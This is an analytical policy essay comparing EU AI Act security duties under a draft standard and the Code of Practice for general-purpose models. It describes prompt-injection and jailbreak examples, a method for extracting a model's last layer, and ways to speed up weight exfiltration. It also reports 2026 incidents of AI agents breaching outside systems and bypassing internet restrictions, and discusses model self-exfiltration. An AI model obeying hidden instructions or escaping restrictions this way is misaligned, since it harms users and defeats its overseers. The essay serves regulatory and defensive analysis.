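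*Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, briefly describes three of the levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops more advanced crime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that is the priority target of a state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to write requirements for the top level, describes that level as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

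The March draft required signatories to meet at least level 3 "or equivalent" and to work towards higher levels. They had to defend against well-resourced groups below the level of a state and against insiders, both human and AI. They had to protect unpublished weights and "associated assets", such as training data, training code and algorithmic insights.

The final text has no numbered security level. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's note, also records that the drafters dropped a commitment to research and implement stricter measures in line with level 4 when they shortened the chapter. The final text still cites the RAND report as an example of guidance. In the Model Report, a provider describes how far its measures align with international standards or with such guidance.

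The attackers changed much less. Ten professionals with several months and €1 million look much like the crime syndicates of level 3, and the list still includes insiders, among them AI models. So the final Code seems to keep roughly the level 3 attacker as its minimum without naming that level.

The loss of the number still matters because RAND attached a benchmark of security measures to each level. Under the March draft, an outsider could have compared a company's measures with the level 3 benchmark. Under the final text, the company describes its own measures and argues that they would stop the attackers it has named. The final text also requires "appropriate" measures instead of the March draft's "state-of-the-art" ones, although according to a recital, these will often have to be at least state of the art.

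The final version also protects fewer things. The measures in Appendix 4 mostly concern the weights, while recital 115 of the AI Act also lists algorithms and data sets. The drafters may have focused on weights because knowledge of algorithms is hard to secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. But Article 55(1)(d) has not changed, and a provider that protected only its weights would be taking a narrow view of the recital.

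### Outsiders, insiders and the model itself

The draft standard describes its attackers in much less detail. In the sample from iTeh Standards, the introduction uses the phrase "unauthorized third parties" from Article 15(5), and the definition of cybersecurity uses "malicious third parties". Neither phrase indicates how skilled or well funded the attackers are. The only public heading about who the attackers are is the one for the subclause on their knowledge.

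Employees are not obviously third parties, but the draft defines other terms more widely. A cybersecurity incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets, whoever caused it. This would include an engineer mistakenly uploading the weights to the wrong server. A provider could therefore use the draft to think about insiders, although the public part contains no instruction to do so. Signatories of the Code must consider insiders.

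The difference is greatest where the insider threat is the model itself. The Code defines "self-exfiltration" as a model accessing its own weights in secure storage or transferring them out. Sandboxes are Appendix 4's main measure against this.

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that this concern is realistic. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools.) METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity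 tests*, 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

These incidents show that an agent can go well beyond its authorisation without an outside attacker telling it to, and that a laboratory's barriers may fail to stop it. They are not evidence that models are trying to escape. In the July cases, the agents had been assigned to hack, and they went after targets they should not have been able to reach. Anthropic's evaluations were also misconfigured. Breaking into another company's systems is different from a model copying its own weights.

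Even the Code's security commitment fits these cases imperfectly, because Commitment 6 covers theft of a model and unauthorised access to it but not the protection of other companies from the model. A good sandbox would help with both, and other parts of the Code cover what Commitment 6 leaves out. Loss of control over a model is one of the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Under Commitment 9, a provider that learns of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to report it to the AI Office, and the examples include cyberattacks and self-exfiltration.

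The draft standard's public definitions always treat the AI system as the target of an attack. The closest they come to treating it as the threat is prompt injection, where a model acts against its intended use, but on instructions written by an outsider. An agent that oversteps its limits without an attacker might have a model flaw, but the draft is about people who exploit flaws.

The omission is reasonable for most high-risk systems. A tool that ranks job applications has little ability to break into another company's systems, and the AI Act deals with a system's unwanted behaviour through other requirements, such as human oversight. But the omission is serious in a data centre where a developer tests its most capable agents.

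### Whose harm counts

The two texts reflect the difference in harm between the two legal duties. Under the draft standard, the appropriate level of security depends on the system's intended purpose, operating context and foreseeable misuse. For the recruitment tool, the worst outcome of an attack might be that thousands of people lose a fair chance of a job. That harm is serious, but it happens through the tool, to people the tool affects, and the company can identify most of them in advance.

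A thief who steals a general-purpose model runs the copy outside the provider's product, on their own computers and for their own purposes. The people harmed may never have heard of the provider. Even the intended purpose of a general-purpose model is hard to state.

The Code instead begins with harm to society. Samwald and colleagues list four systemic risks that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
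- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

They count a model's vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security among the possible sources of these risks.

Theft matters so much because a model is far cheaper to run than to create, which makes its weights attractive to thieves. In figures from 2024, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes). Thieves also escape the provider's monitoring, filters and power to close an account.

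Once someone has copied a model's weights, the provider can close the gap that let them in, but it can't take the copy back. Nearly all the value of its security measures therefore lies in preventing the theft or noticing it while it is still going on. By contrast, if someone poisons a recruitment tool's training data, the company can still repair the damage, so all five kinds of measure in clause 10 of the draft standard are useful.

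### A stated attacker or a judgement in context

The draft standard lets each provider set its level of protection based on its own risk assessment. The Code sets a minimum by requiring every signatory to plan for the ten professionals and the insiders, regardless of that assessment.

Supporters of the draft's approach could reply that judging risk in context makes a standard stricter when more is at stake. The developer of a model that could help build a weapon would find a severe risk under clause 9 and would have to choose strong measures under clause 10. Such a standard might even demand more than the Code's minimum, because a company that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service would have to prepare for it, and €1 million would be a small budget for such a service.

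The reply is right in principle, but the level of security a provider can justify depends heavily on which losses it counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model cost €80 million to train and the provider puts the chance of theft at one in a thousand per year. If the provider counts only its own investment, the expected loss is €80,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one security engineer. If it also counts a one in a hundred chance that the thief causes a disaster costing €100 billion, the expected loss rises by €1 million a year.

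The draft has two definitions of risk. One covers harm to anyone, while a note to the other refers to harm to an organisation. A conscientious provider could therefore include the disaster in its risk calculation, but another could leave it out and still claim to have followed the text.

The probability is even harder to judge. If the chance of theft were one in fifty instead of one in a thousand, both results would be twenty times higher, and nobody has the data to choose between the two figures. RAND warns that known attacks are only a subset of all attacks and that the most capable attackers often go undetected for years, so an estimate based on past incidents would tend to be too low. The Code's minimum avoids this problem because a signatory must be able to withstand the ten professionals even if it considers them unlikely to attack.

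A more basic problem with the reply is that a standard can only require more of the things it covers. If the stakes rise, a provider following prEN 18282 would do more against data poisoning, adversarial inputs and the other attacks in clause 10. But it would not have to encrypt its weights more strongly or restrict access to its data centres, however severe the risk found in an assessment under the draft, because such measures are conventional cybersecurity and outside the draft's scope.

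The Code's approach has weaknesses too. Above the minimum, it also relies on the provider to judge which other attackers to expect and which measures are appropriate. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about the strongest ones, on which the Code gives the least guidance. Eight of the 38 ways to steal weights are probably infeasible for the three weaker categories of attacker but feasible for the two strongest. A provider that planned only for the minimum might not defend against any of the eight.

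The minimum also rises over time, though its wording stays the same. The Code defines its outside attackers by their number, time and money, not by the techniques they use. As attack tools improve, ten professionals with €1 million can do more, and a signatory has to keep up. This is sensible, but it means a signatory can't establish once and for all that it meets its Security Goal.

A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security rules identifies four foundations of a working regime: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Naming an attacker also helps with verification, because a red team with roughly the same staff, time and budget as the attackers in the Security Goal can try to reach the weights. If the team succeeds, the company has missed its goal, but a failed attempt is only limited evidence of safety, since another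 team might have succeeded. Without a named attacker in the standard, the testers and the company would first have to agree on how hard the testers should try.

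## Do attacks through a model's inputs mean the same thing in both regimes?

Attacks through a model's inputs mean only partly the same thing in both regimes. The techniques are the same, but the draft standard and the Code use different tests for which results matter. The draft's test is whether an attack turns a system away from its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Under the Code, an attack matters if its result adds to a systemic risk.

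### Four kinds of attack

The sample of the draft from iTeh Standards defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that makes an AI system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. For instance, someone could alter a photograph of a mole with noise too faint for a doctor to notice, so that a diagnostic tool labels the mole harmless instead of suspicious. The draft also uses a broader term, model evasion, for any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

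In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives instructions straight to the system. A customer might tell an online shop's chatbot that he is its supervisor and that it must approve his refund. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in something the system will read later. A product review might include a line telling any AI assistant to recommend that product, and a user who asks an assistant to compare products never sees the line.

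In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to drop its safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison might explain it to someone who claims to be writing a thriller. The draft's roughly alphabetical list of definitions has no entry for jailbreaking between "integrity" and "likelihood", where it would appear.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to get content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user's intent, for example to steal their data.

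The draft's definition of direct prompt injection does not depend on this distinction, so it could include many jailbreaks, in which the user supplies crafted instructions. A paying customer may not be an "unauthorised third party", the phrase in Article 15(5), but customers have permission only to use the model, not to switch off its safeguards, so a sensible reading would include them. The larger difficulty is that both definitions of prompt injection require an attempt to influence the system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use".

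### What is a general-purpose model's intended use?

It is easy to say what counts as an attack through a high-risk system's inputs, because the system has an intended purpose. The AI Act defines this as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under Recital 74, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes in its guidance on recruitment tools, high-risk systems should have cybersecurity that is appropriate "in light of their intended purpose". A tool for ranking job applicants is meant to rank them on their qualifications, so making it rank them on something else is an attack.

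Suppose a user persuades a general-purpose model to explain in detail how a pesticide damages the nervous system. A product for hospital poison centres is meant to give such answers, but a homework helper for children may not be. The model and the answer are the same in both products, so a developer who sells to both companies can't tell from the answer alone whether an attack took place.

The draft's other definitions have the same problem. The draft defines an adversarial example as a small change to "a typical or expected input", but people send a general-purpose model everything from shopping lists to legal contracts, and a jailbreak can run to several pages. It defines model evasion as altering "correct behaviour", but a request for a poem has no correct answer in the way that a question about whether a mole is suspicious does.

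A developer could solve part of the problem by writing down what its model is for. Under Measure 7.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories already give the AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its standing instructions. An attack would then be an attempt to make the model depart from this specification.

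This would work for many ordinary cases, but the developer writes the specification. If the specification lists no topics to refuse, a user who gets help with a weapon has not made the model depart from it. The provider of a high-risk system also chooses its intended purpose, but that choice matters less because the purpose usually determines who could be hurt. A specification would also treat trivial and serious departures alike, so tricking a model into writing a rude limerick would count as an attack just as much as tricking it into helping with a weapon.

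The phrase "foreseeable misuse" in the draft's introduction helps a provider decide how much protection is appropriate, but it doesn't change the definitions of the attacks. Misuse of a general-purpose model is certainly foreseeable, but if the model has no safeguard on some dangerous topic, a user can simply ask about it without any crafted input.

Under the Code, the test is the harm that could follow. A provider therefore has to consider a model's help with a weapon whether the user tricked the model or just asked, but does not have to consider a rude limerick.

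### Is a jailbreak a security problem or a safety problem?

The AI Act's recitals and the Code differ on this question. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, the Commission's online copy of the recital, lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that cybersecurity protection for a systemic-risk model should consider. A jailbreak is a clear example.

Commitment 6 of the Code, on security, cites recital 115 but leaves the circumvention of safety measures out of its stated aim, and none of the measures in Appendix 4 is meant to stop a jailbreak. Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, covers the subject instead, and it cites recital 114, not recital 115. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model a little further so that it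 stops refusing harmful requests.

The Code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The drafters' decision to group jailbreaks with these makes sense, because training a model to refuse is nearly the same job as training it to keep refusing when users try to jailbreak it, and the same people would probably do both.

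The classification matters little for a company that signs the whole Code, because the company has to meet both commitments. It matters more for the use of the draft standard, because attacks through inputs are a main subject of prEN 18282 but Commitment 6 barely covers them. A provider that relied on Commitment 6 alone to interpret Article 55(1)(d) would find little use for the draft's clauses on evasion and prompt injection. Recital 115 supports using those clauses, although a recital is not binding.

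The two commitments also differ in scope and strictness. The exemption for models weaker than a freely downloadable one applies only to Commitment 6, so the provider of such a model still needs robust safeguards under Commitment 5. But Commitment 5 has no equivalent of the ten professionals with €1 million. Appendix 3 says that a provider's evaluators should be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also test safeguards under adversarial pressure, more thoroughly the more the provider relies on them. For example, a developer must test a filter thoroughly if that filter is its main reason for considering the risk of biological attacks acceptable.

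### One hidden instruction under both duties

Suppose a company licenses a systemic-risk model from its developer and builds a recruitment assistant on it. The assistant reads CVs and reference letters, ranks the applicants and writes a summary for the recruiter. One applicant's reference letter contains an instruction, in print too small to notice, to rank her first and not to mention the instruction. The assistant does both, and the recruiter sees an ordinary summary.

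Under the draft standard, this is an indirect prompt injection. The company that built the assistant has to act because it is the provider of a high-risk system. It can remove hidden text before the model reads a document, but only the developer of the licensed model can retrain it to better distinguish instructions from other text.

The developer probably has no duty to act on this letter, because one unfairly filled vacancy is not a systemic risk. Its duties do apply to models inside other companies' products, since the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114* covers both standalone and embedded models.

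The answer changes if the hidden instruction tells a company's assistant to send out the company's files, and if the same text works on thousands of assistants built on the same model. That could amount to a large-scale cyberattack, a risk every signatory of the Code must consider. The Code covers models, not systems, but under it providers should take into account the software into which others may foreseeably integrate a model, and evaluators must test the model with the tools it is likely to have. So the model's provider would have to look for this weakness, while each company would still have to protect its own assistant.

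An ordinary office assistant is a harder case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking answer and misses the deadline.

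*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. If this assistant isn't high-risk, its maker has no duty under Article 15(5). The model's developer has a cybersecurity duty only if such failures reach a systemic scale. Unless another law applies, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, there may be nobody with a cybersecurity duty to prevent this ordinary attack.

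### How well do defences hold?

Published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When attackers could tailor their attempts to each defence and had ample computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate was as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario.

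These figures show that attackers can break the defences, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. The team deliberately ignored cost, and it warns against comparing the defences because the tests differed. A defence that only slows attackers down may still be useful against casual ones. But a provider that tried only the standard attacks would have concluded that two nearly useless defences worked.

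Dziemian and colleagues instead measured how whole models resist indirect prompt injection. In a three-week public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios involving software tools, programming and computer screens. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

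These rates count single attempts, including those of beginners, so they are not directly comparable with the 90% figure. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995^200) and more than a 99% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Still, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

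In other ways the competition was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. They could see the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would often have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The organisers planned to repeat the exercise because such results go out of date quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026.

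### What would a passed test show?

For a single high-risk system, a pass under the draft's adversarial testing clause could be quite informative, because the provider knows which documents its product reads, which tools it can use and who gains from fooling it. The result would still depend on the pass mark, which the law doesn't set. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an analysis of the robustness requirements, notes that Article 15 sets general objectives without metrics or thresholds.

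A developer testing a general-purpose model knows much less, because each company that builds on the model adds its own instructions, documents and tools. A model might ignore hidden instructions in emails but follow them in a spreadsheet, and a mistake that would be harmless in a chat window could be expensive in an assistant that can make payments. A pass would show that the model resisted certain attacks by certain testers in the settings they tried, but not that any particular product was safe.

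The pass mark would also mean something different. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recruitment tool receives 200 CVs with hidden instructions a year and that one in 200 works. The result is one unfair ranking a year, which the tool's provider might accept. If 5,000 companies build similar tools on one model, the same rate produces 5,000 unfair rankings a year. The rate would probably rise, too, because anyone who found an instruction that worked could reuse it against all 5,000 tools. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models, so not every attack transfers.

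For the worst systemic risks, even a very low rate of successful attacks may be too high. An unfair ranking of job applicants affects one vacancy, but a single complete answer about a biological weapon could be enough for the person who wanted it. The developer would have to rely on noticing the failed attempts and blocking that person before one succeeded.

One advantage of reuse is that a developer that hosts its model can correct a weakness for every product at once, whereas 5,000 separate tools would each need their own correction. This doesn't help with copies that people have already downloaded. Model-level tests are also useful to buyers, since a company choosing a model would want to know that attacks succeeded 17 times as often against one as against another.

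### Which parts of the draft carry over?

The draft's descriptions of how the attacks work would suit a systemic-risk model as they stand, because instructions reach a model either from the user or through something it reads, whatever the model is for. The steps in the testing clause would also apply. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that testers should assume an attacker who knows the defence and can adapt to it.

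Many developers put a filter in front of a general-purpose model to decide whether a request is dangerous, and the draft's definition of model evasion could apply to these filters unchanged. Like the tool that examines moles, such a filter has a narrow purpose and, in most cases, a correct answer. The definition makes little sense for the model behind the filter.

The phrase "contrary to its intended use" would need replacing. The standard could use the developer's specification to identify when a model has departed from its intended behaviour. It could use the Code's systemic risks to decide which departures matter and to add cases where no one had to trick the model. The acceptance criteria would have to count harm across all the products that contain the model. Subclause 10.6, the short one on generative models, would probably need the most new text.

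## Does the draft cover the theft of model weights?

The draft standard covers attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers, but probably not the copying of weights from a provider's own machines. It defines both as one attack, "model theft", although they work differently and require different defences.

Exfiltration is copying the file that contains the weights. For example, someone with an engineer's stolen password might log in to the server that holds the file and send it to a computer abroad. In extraction, the thief sends the model a large number of questions, as a customer would, and uses the answers to work out some of the weights or to build a model that behaves similarly, without ever accessing the file.

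### Two definitions that don't fit together

Definition 3.2.33 in the sample from iTeh Standards gives five names for the same attack, including "model exfiltration" and "model extraction attack". The attacker copies the model, its parameters or "sufficient parts thereof", either "through direct access" or by sending inputs and observing the outputs.

A note also classes model theft as a confidentiality attack. Definition 3.2.7 describes such attacks as compromising a system's confidentiality, for instance by extracting or inferring information about its training data, parameters or proprietary behaviour. According to a note to that definition, they "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". This fits the false customer, but the thief who logs in to a file server may never see an answer from the model.

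Copying through direct access is therefore a confidentiality attack under one definition but apparently not under the other. The word "interfaces" appears beside "outputs" and "responses", which suggests that it means the interface of the AI system. A wider reading that included a file server's interface would reconcile the definitions, but the note's examples also support the narrower reading. They are model extraction, membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model), all of which attackers normally carry out by querying the model.

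The mismatch probably arose because the two definitions have different origins. The committee took definition 3.2.33 from ISO/IEC DIS 27090, a draft international standard on threats to AI systems, and lists two changes. It added the words "or its parameter" and the note about confidentiality attacks. The phrase "through direct access" is not a listed change, so it seems to have been carried over from the international text. Definition 3.2.7 cites no source, so the committee probably wrote it itself.

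### A broad and a narrow reading

On a broad reading, the draft covers exfiltration because weights are an asset that the provider has to protect. Several parts of the public text support this:

- The draft defines an attack as, among other things, an attempt to "steal" an asset.
- It has a subclause on cybersecurity-relevant assets (6.3) and a compulsory annex on AI-specific ones (Annex D), and it defines model weights separately.
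- A note to the definition of cybersecurity risk mentions vulnerabilities in the system's "supporting infrastructure".

On a narrow reading, the draft covers only theft through the model's interface. Its introduction leaves out conventional cybersecurity, and a stolen password is a conventional problem even when it gives access to model weights. The scope clause describes the technical measures as addressing "AI-specific vulnerabilities", and the headings on vulnerabilities and threats (7.3 and 8.3) contain the same restriction.

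The public text better supports the narrow reading. The exclusion in the introduction is explicit and deliberate, while the main evidence for the broad reading is a phrase that the committee seems to have inherited. The other evidence shows that weights matter under the draft, but not that the draft includes measures to prevent their theft. A provider would probably list its weights as an asset and their theft as a threat, then rely on its ordinary security programme to prevent it. A requirement in subclause 10.4.1 to encrypt weights, for example, would weaken this conclusion, but nothing in the headings suggests one.

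The narrow reading also suits the products for which the committee wrote the draft. A provider that only rents its model from a developer has no weights to guard. Suppose, though, that a recruitment agency steals the weights of a tool that ranks job applicants. It can try thousands of CVs unnoticed on its own computers and find the hidden text that raises a score most. The theft matters mainly because it helps the agency attack the real tool, and the tool's provider can still defend against that attack. With a systemic-risk model, however, the harm can begin as soon as the thief runs the copy.

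### What can someone learn from a model's answers?

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the best-known extraction attack on commercial language models. The attack recovers a model's last layer by exploiting a bottleneck there.

Before a language model produces a token, it multiplies its internal state of h numbers by a matrix, W, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the internal state. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

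Suppose a toy model has an internal state of two numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. For each question, the attacker gets a list of five scores, all calculated from the two numbers in the internal state. Once the attacker has two independent lists, every later list is a combination of them. By counting the independent lists, the attacker can learn that h, the size of the internal state, is two.

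Carlini and colleagues did this with real models by sending more than h random prompts and collecting the lists of scores in a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that shows how many independent directions a matrix contains. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose h is 2,048, the calculation gave 2,047. The same calculation also gives the attacker the last layer, W, multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

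Commercial services did not show customers all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score. An attacker could work out the full list of scores by raising different tokens into the visible group.

The researchers recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension, h, for less than $200, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved extracting the layers, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

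But the last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run the model with that layer alone. In the largest LLaMA model that the researchers tested, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4%). The researchers explain that older methods for recovering a complete network do not scale to commercial language models, which are far larger, have more complicated components and give answers of limited precision. In 2024, RAND's experts disagreed about whether extracting a model's weights was plausible, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

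It is unclear whether 0.4% would be a "sufficient part" under definition 3.2.33, because the draft does not specify what the part must be sufficient for. Definition 3.2.7 fits better, since the attack reveals information about model parameters.

### Copying the behaviour instead of the weights

A thief may not need the original weights to copy a model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another until the two give similar answers. The new model has different weights and is often smaller. Developers regularly distill their own models to make cheaper versions, so distillation is a form of theft only when the developer has no right to the answers.

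Distillation can be inexpensive if the model has a narrow task. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) copied two commercial embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The outputs used for training cost about $88 from OpenAI's model and $68 from Cohere's, and the total cost was under $300. These prices do not apply to general-purpose models, which have far more behaviour to copy.

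In February 2026, Anthropic alleged much larger campaigns. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and used the answers to improve their own models. The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations.

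If the figures are right, the average account had about 670 exchanges. An office worker who asks 30 questions a day would reach that number in a little over a month. RAND's security measures include a cap on queries from one set of login details, but a cap that allowed that worker's normal use would hardly have slowed these campaigns. The provider would instead have to notice that thousands of accounts were acting together.

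Distillation doesn't fit the draft's definition of model theft well, because the attacker ends up with a different model rather than a copy. Definition 3.2.7 again fits better, since it includes reconstructing "proprietary system behaviour". A provider that worked through subclause 10.4 would therefore have good reason to look for distillation campaigns. This could help the provider of a systemic-risk model, because the Code's Appendix 4 concentrates on the weights themselves. Still, a distilled model is usually less capable than the original, and the laboratory that trains it needs its own computing power and expertise, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the full model and needs only the means to run it.

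### How could a thief reach the weights?

The 38 routes to a model's weights in RAND's 2024 report fall into nine categories. The examples below simplify the report's descriptions.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
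| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Reconstructing weights from answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a machine |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

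Only one of the nine categories is specific to AI, and it contains five of the 38 routes (13%). Two of these are extraction and distillation. In the other three, which can be steps towards exfiltration, the attacker gets harmful code to run by exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with its supply chain or writing a prompt that triggers the code.

The draft could therefore help against some exfiltration even on the narrow reading. It covers prompt injection, and it defines an attack in which someone hides code in a model file. RAND describes a real prompt injection attack on MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn questions into computer code. The attacker's prompt made GPT-3 write code that exposed the application's environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. An attacker who got into a model provider's systems this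 way might then reach the weights by conventional means.

The number of routes in a category doesn't measure how often thieves would use them. RAND found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of the 38 routes in the real world, but mostly to steal things other than model weights. Its experts largely agreed about the conventional digital routes, and most thought the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was very uncertain.

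A later RAND study, on algorithmic insights, lists 44 attack routes in the same nine categories, and again only five are AI-specific. Experts in the study thought even the weakest attackers could use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A misconfigured system could also expose model weights.

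The frontier model leaks that RAND counts are those of a Meta language model in 2023 and, arguably, a Mistral model, whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The report also describes a case that involved no model but shows how much data one mistake can release. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token gave access to more files than the company intended.

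### How long does it take to copy a model?

The size of a large model gives its owner some protection against theft, because the weights take time to copy. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at ten megabits per second.

A thief who starts at midnight on the faster connection could copy the whole file before anyone arrives at work. On the slower one, the security team has more than two weeks to notice the theft. If the team stops the transfer after nine days, the thief has about half the file, which is probably of little use.

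The slower connection can still carry the model's normal traffic, because answers are much smaller than weights. A 750-word answer is roughly 4.5 kilobytes of text, so ten megabits per second can carry more than 250 such answers every second. Few legitimate activities require sending two terabytes out of the building.

There are several ways around such a limit:

- The thief could compress the weights. At half a byte per parameter, the copy would be less accurate but would take only 4.6 days on the slower connection.
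- If the provider runs the model on 100 machines, each with its own limit of ten megabits per second, a thief who controls them all could take a different part from each. The total speed would be one gigabit per second, and the copying would again take 4.4 hours.
- The thief could carry the weights out on a portable drive, for which the speed of the connection is irrelevant.

Encryption keys are another weak point. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit strength, but a 256-bit key crosses the slower connection in about 26 millionths of a second. If thieves already have the encrypted file, perhaps from a badly guarded backup, a limit on outgoing data won't stop them from getting the key. RAND notes that signals leaking from a computer are generally too slow to carry the weights but can carry a key.

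A limit on outgoing data would do almost nothing against distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported had returned 750 words, the answers would have totaled about 72 gigabytes. That is less than 4% of the two-terabyte file, and the slower connection could carry the answers in 16 hours.

### Do the draft's headings include these defences?

Since thieves can get around a limit on outgoing data, a provider also needs access control and encryption. For example, an engineer who tests a model needs only its answers, so the provider can give her an interface that returns them without giving her access to the weights.

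Encryption in use, or confidential computing, is meant to protect the weights while the model runs, when ordinary encryption cannot. RAND illustrates the danger with LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers revealed in January 2024. It let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory, which might include model weights. RAND places both confidential computing and hardware-enforced output limits at its level 4, which aims to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups.

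The table compares these defences with the draft's headings and adds one defence aimed at extraction.

| Defence | Against exfiltration | Against extraction | Closest place in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows copying, so that the company can notice it | Almost no effect | 10.4.5, "Control", on the broad reading only |
| Access control | Keeps most people and programs away from the weights | Little effect on someone with a customer account | No heading of its own; optional Annex B.3 covers information security management |
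| Encryption in use | Hides the weights from other software on the machine | No effect | 10.4.1, "Prevent", on the broad reading only |
| Limits on queries and on the detail in answers | No effect | Makes the attack slower or less precise | 10.4.1, "Prevent", on either reading |

No heading names any of the defences against exfiltration. They could appear in subclause 10.4, on confidentiality attacks, but it has little room for them. It takes up about three pages in the paged sample from iTeh Standards and must also cover attacks that reveal training data. A bank could also use all three defences to protect customer records, so a drafter who strictly applied the exclusion of conventional cybersecurity would leave them out.

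The five kinds of measure in subclause 10.4 suit extraction better, because a provider can change what its service shows and act against suspicious accounts. For example, OpenAI and Google changed their services in 2024 to resolve a weakness that someone had found.

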